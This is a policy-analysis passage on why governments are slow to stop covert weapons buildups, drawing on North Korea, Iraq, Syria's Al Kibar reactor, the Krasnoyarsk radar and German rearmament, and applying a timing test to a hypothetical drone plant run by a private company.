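The main obstacle to stopping North Korea's nuclear program was the harm a war would probably do. In the early 1990s, North Korea's declarations about plutonium did not match what inspectors found, and it refused a special inspection. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered using force but feared hundreds of thousands of casualties. Few allies would support even economic sanctions, because North Korea had threatened to answer them with military action.

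That October North Korea agreed to freeze its known plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the Americans learned that North Korea was also enriching uranium. Neither power reactor was ever built, though the United States, South Korea and Japan had contributed almost $2.4 billion by the end of 2005. The IAEA declared a violation in January 2003, but the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions for three and a half years, until after North Korea launched seven missiles in July 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that October.

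The Bush administration responded to the test with sanctions and concessions. It returned $25 million in frozen funds and agreed to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but talks still broke down over inspections. Koch and colleagues conclude that opponents of the concessions "had been proven right". But they report that the Obama administration's refusal to negotiate did no better, and the 1994 deal had at least frozen the known reactors for eight years. They think only a credible threat of attack or the loss of Chinese support might have changed North Korea's mind. The United States could not make an attack seem worth the risk, and it did not control China's support.

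The United States and Britain did use force against Iraq, with poor results. They bombed the country in 1998 to punish it for obstructing inspectors, and it cooperated even less. Iraq cooperated more when threatened with invasion in late 2002, but the two countries invaded the following March over banned weapons that it had mostly destroyed soon after the 1991 war. Governments that require less proof will respond faster, but they will also act more often against weapons that don't exist.

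Koch and colleagues suggest that the most important factor may be which side cares more. Germany wanted to be a great power again, and the leaders of Iraq and North Korea believed their survival was at stake, while most of the states trying to restrain them had other concerns. The study also finds that threats of attack or occupation were the most effective pressure in three of the cases. It finds that agreements between two states are easier to enforce than those among many, but this rests on one example, the radar. Because all four states cheated, the cases cannot show how often fear of a response stops other states from cheating.

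### The decision to bomb Al Kibar

Israel took only about five months to act against Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. Photographs from inside the building had shown that it was a reactor, and soon afterwards, in April 2007, Israel shared its evidence with the United States. It bombed the reactor on 6 September.

The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to attack the Syrian reactor. Vice President Dick Cheney was in favour, but the secretaries of state and defence, Condoleezza Rice and Robert Gates, preferred to expose the reactor and put diplomatic pressure on Syria to give it up. The United States had invaded Iraq on faulty weapons intelligence four years earlier, and Bush later recalled telling Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless American intelligence agencies became surer that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme.

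The two governments had much the same evidence but disagreed about how certain they needed to be. Israel considered a nuclear-armed neighbour far more dangerous than a mistaken raid. It also feared that diplomacy would give Syria time to start the reactor, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material.

The building that Israel destroyed in Syria was an unusually easy target. It was a single structure above ground, in a thinly populated area, and Syria had avoided surrounding it with conspicuous defences. Israel then kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the site.

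Israel and the United States detected Syria's reactor before its destruction, and their secrecy helped Israel to surprise Syria. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes the reactor as undetected until it was destroyed, which is true only of the IAEA. The Stimson Center also notes that strikes in 2025 and 2026 damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without eliminating its capabilities. A dispersed drone programme would resemble Iran's nuclear programme more than Syria's, because no single raid could end it.

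### Causes of delay at home and abroad

Better sensors address only some causes of delay. In 1985 SIPRI observed that technical problems stay solved but political progress can quickly reverse, and that the gap between technical ability and political will had grown very wide. Disputes about evidence and law can also distract governments from deciding what to do. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained in the early 1980s that the debate over Soviet violations had become quibbling over technical and legal trivia.

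The table sorts the main causes of delay, with a rough judgment of how much each would slow a government dealing with a company on its own soil.

| Cause | Example | Ordinary company | Company with political protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence | Syria's reactor, 2007 | Little, once officials can look inside | A lot, if protectors block the visit |
| Protecting sources | Britain's informants at Matrix Churchill | Some | A lot, because protectors may learn who talked |
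| Legal thresholds | Japanese police and Aum Shinrikyo | A lot | A lot, because prosecutors can keep asking for more proof |
| Fear of escalation | North Korea, 1994 | Little at first, more as weapons accumulate | A lot, if the security forces might split |
| Rival priorities | The Locarno Pact, 1925 | Some, if the company brings jobs or military contracts | A lot |
| Officials who benefit | The German army's allies in government | Little, unless there is bribery | Usually the main cause |

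Police powers reduce ambiguity the most, because inspectors can open crates. A routine fire or tax inspection might also produce evidence that officials can use in court without exposing the employee who tipped them off.

The law, however, is a bigger obstacle at home. Police need grounds for a warrant, which the company can challenge, whereas Israel bombed Al Kibar without a court's permission. A licence that required large drone and robot makers to admit inspectors would reduce this delay, because officials would not have to prove a suspicion first. Fear of escalation should be smaller at home if police act before the company has many working weapons, which they failed to do with Aum Shinrikyo.

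Political protection removes most of these advantages, because the protectors may control the inspectors, prosecutors and police. They rarely need to defend the company openly, since they can ask for another laboratory test, refer the case to a different department or warn about lost jobs, all of which may sound reasonable. Foreign governments may recognize these tactics, but they face the same fears and competing interests as in the historical cases.

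### A timing test

These delays can be added up. The authorities stop a buildup only if

detection + identification + decision + action < time needed for the buildup

The detection stage lasts from the start of work until someone notices it, and the other stages follow in order. The stages can overlap, but a long delay in one can still cancel out all the time saved in the others.

The American response to the Krasnoyarsk radar was slow. Work on the radar apparently began in 1981 or 1982, and the Americans took between 7 and 30 months to notice it. They took another 19 months to declare it a violation without qualification, in February 1985, and 55 more to obtain a promise to dismantle it. That promise therefore came 81 to 104 months after work began. Soviet radars of this kind usually took 60 to 84 months to build, so one built on schedule would probably have been ready before the promise.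 But this one was behind schedule. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought it was still at an early stage, and it never came into operation.

German tank production in the 1930s left the Allies far less time to respond. Koch and colleagues report that the arms company Krupp was supposed to deliver 100 tanks by March 1934 and 650 more by March 1935. Krupp may have delivered late, but the plan allowed only twelve months for the 650. If the Allies had taken three months to notice the work and three to identify it, they would have had six left to decide and act. A decade earlier, they had inspectors in Germany, yet most of the violations reported in December 1924 were still unresolved 25 months later. In 1934 they had no inspectors there, and Hitler renounced the treaty limits in March 1935, the month the last tanks were due.

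Stopping a buildup may become too dangerous before the buildup is complete. North Korea could already deter an attack in 1994, before it had tested a nuclear weapon. Hitler deterred one in 1936 with an army much weaker than it looked. Russia's drone factory at Alabuga kept growing after it was exposed because Russia already had nuclear weapons and air defences. The Krasnoyarsk radar provided no such deterrent, so the Soviet Union could have dismantled it even after it was finished.

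A private company would usually have no such protection at the start. Suppose the authorities notice the hypothetical eighteen-month drone plant in month ten and take two months to identify it. If they then take 126 days to organise a search, as Japan's police did with Aum Shinrikyo, they arrive early in month seventeen, less than two months before the eighteen months are up. A minister who wanted to protect the company would only have to delay the search by two months.
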